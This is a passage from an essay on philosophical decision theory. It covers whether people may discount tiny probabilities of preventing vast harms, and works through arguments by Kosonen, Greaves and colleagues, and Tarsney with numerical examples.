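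With more people, the loss can even be certain. Suppose the vast harm will arrive by one of a billion equally likely routes unless someone closes that route, and each of a billion people can close a different one. They would be sure to prevent the harm if they all acted, but it will happen if they all ignore their one-in-a-billion chance of closing the right route.

Kosonen concludes that people who discount small probabilities should consider whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. They could do this by choosing a threshold so low that these dilemmas do not arise, or by evaluating everyone's choices together, as Monton does with one person's many car journeys. Kosonen argues that the No Difference Argument fails whether or not people should consider the group. If they should, their joint influence on existential risk is large enough to count. If they should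 not, discounting is implausible because it leads to disasters like the asteroid.

Whether the group's influence is large enough depends on the threshold. Kosonen estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. That reduction is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's, which would cost $10 billion to reach at the same rate. The estimate covers AI catastrophes in general, so the reduction for s-risks could be much smaller.

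The contributions must also be sufficiently independent. Kosonen points out that if a vast number of people each paid Pascal's mugger, the chance that any of them would be rewarded would still be tiny, because every reward depends on the mugger having magical powers. Work on s-risks could have a similar weakness. If there were only a one-in-a-million chance that anyone could influence the vast harm, a million people together could lower its probability by at most one in a million.

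It is less clear why the group's chances should matter to someone who controls only their own act. Kosonen mentions several possible answers:

- Groups have reasons to act, and their members have reasons to do their part.
- A person can help to bring about a result even if it would have happened without them.
- People should follow the rules that would have the best consequences if everyone accepted them.
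- One person's choice is evidence of what similar people will choose, and evidential decision theory takes such evidence into account.

Each answer has to specify who belongs to the group. Kosonen imagines many planets, each with its own approaching asteroid and one unreliable defence system. If the inhabitants consider only their own planet, none of them act and every planet is lost, although some would probably have survived if all had tried. But if they count everyone in the universe, what they should do depends on the choices of distant strangers, and they may have no idea how many there are.

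### Caring about the difference or about the victims

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, question the concern with one's own influence more directly. They argue that a benevolent person wants the world to be better, and that wanting to make a difference oneself can conflict with that desire. In one example, Jon can help after a landslide. If it is severe, his help will save six people and 14 others will die. If it is mild, his help will save two people and one other will die. If Jon most wants to make a big difference, he should hope that the landslide is severe.

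Jon's hope does no damage, because he cannot affect the landslide. But the same attitude can lead to bad choices when people are uncertain. The table adapts an example from Greaves and colleagues to years of suffering, and the number of years depends on a coin toss.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 30 |
| First act | 10 | 20 |
| Second act | 20 | 9 |

The first act prevents 10 years of suffering for certain. The second prevents either none or 21, so someone who is averse to risk in the difference they make may choose the first. But the first act leaves an even chance of 10 or 20 years of suffering, while the second leaves an even chance of 9 or 20. The second act stochastically dominates the first, and the people who might suffer have no reason to care which side of the coin leads to which result.

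Such preferences can also lead to a worse result by their own standard when two people share them. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does some slight harm, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. If both choose the risky project, exactly one of them will succeed. Each prefers the safe project because the risky one might achieve nothing. Together they therefore save four lives and do slight harm twice, but if both had chosen the risky project, they would have saved four lives for certain and done no harm. Greaves and colleagues admit that benevolent people can also fail to achieve the best result, for instance when each has false beliefs about what the other will do. But Rio and Renzo make no such mistake, so the worse result comes only from their preferences.

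These examples concern risk aversion rather than discounting. Greaves and colleagues connect the two with the example of Evie, who has $1,000 to give and perhaps a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of preventing human extinction. They note that ignoring tiny probabilities would justify her preference for global health only if she applied the rule to the difference she makes, since the probability of extinction is not tiny. They expect applying the rule this way to cause very similar problems, and cite Kosonen.

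Evie could reply that her influence on extinction is guesswork, while trials have measured the effects of health programmes. Greaves and colleagues answer with another pair of choosers. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Bussaba must bet that a ball drawn from an urn will be black, and Rochana that it will be red, but each can choose which urn to bet on. A win on the first urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the second saves slightly more. If both choose the same urn, exactly one of them wins. If both dislike unknown odds, they therefore choose the first urn and save exactly 10 lives, although they would certainly have saved more by both choosing the second.

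### Defending the discount

One defence is that a person who devotes their life to a long shot will probably make sacrifices for nothing, and may reasonably want a more meaningful life than that. Greaves and colleagues reply that if the meaning is supposed to come from being benevolent, it makes little sense to seek it by acting against benevolence, though they do not claim that the wish is immoral. This is a good reply to a donor who wants to help as much as possible, but it has less force against the diplomat, who may also want some say in how she spends her life.

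Another defence of discounting accepts the Each-We Dilemmas. In a comment below *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, an online account of Kosonen's argument, a reader points out that nobody gets to choose what everyone else does. Each person has to compare the results of their own options, and the group's chance of success is not one of those results. Following a rule that would be best for everyone could make things worse if others do not follow it. This answers the charge that a lone discounter is inconsistent, but it is a less satisfying defence of discounting as a theory for everyone, since a world full of discounters would let the asteroid hit.

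A better defence compares the acts' possible outcomes directly, rather than comparing each act with doing nothing. Tarsney describes a view called quantile discounting, which lines up each act's possible outcomes from worst to best and compares the acts one slice of probability at a time. On this view, an act is better if it has better outcomes over a large enough range of probability and worse ones over only a tiny range. Preventing a year of suffering whatever else happens improves every slice, while lowering the chance of the vast harm by one in a billion improves only a billionth of them. Preventing the year of suffering is therefore better, whether the initial chance of the vast harm is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. *Better difference-making views* similarly suggests sorting the outcomes so that the circumstances they occur in no longer matter. Quantile discounting never ranks a stochastically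 dominated act above the act that dominates it, so it avoids the mistake in the coin example.

But this view leads to cyclic preferences too. Suppose a number from 1 to 1,000,000 will be drawn at random, and a million years of suffering will follow whatever the number is. Someone offers to shorten the suffering by one year for every number but add a million years if the number is 1. A person who ignores chances below one in 100,000 accepts. The next offer again removes a year for every number but adds a million years if the number is 2, and so on. After a million trades, the suffering for each number has been shortened by a million years and lengthened by a million. The person is back where they started, although every trade seemed an improvement.

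Tarsney admits that cycles this long would be hard for anyone to exploit, but still finds them unacceptable. Tarsney instead permits the incomplete preferences described earlier, so a person may refuse many long shots without deciding in advance about every possible trade. This seems the most defensible way to discount one's own influence, because it does not require the person to make every trade in the cycle.

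The permission does not cover an act if another option stochastically dominates it. By Tarsney's earlier result, uncertainty about the rest of the universe can make a long shot dominant. If that uncertainty spanned more than about a billion years of suffering, lowering the chance of the vast harm by one in a billion would dominate preventing one year of suffering for certain.

Tarsney applies this result to a donor with $3,500, about enough to save one life through a public health programme. On an optimistic estimate, the same money could lower the risk of human extinction by about one in three billion. Even allowing for the possibility that humanity survives but achieves little, Tarsney thinks that preventing extinction would very likely dominate. The permission is more useful when a person's link to disaster is remote. Anyone might unknowingly be carrying a new disease that could wipe out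 humanity. Expected value theory might require them to wear full protective equipment to work every day and never eat at a restaurant, but Tarsney's view permits them to eat out.
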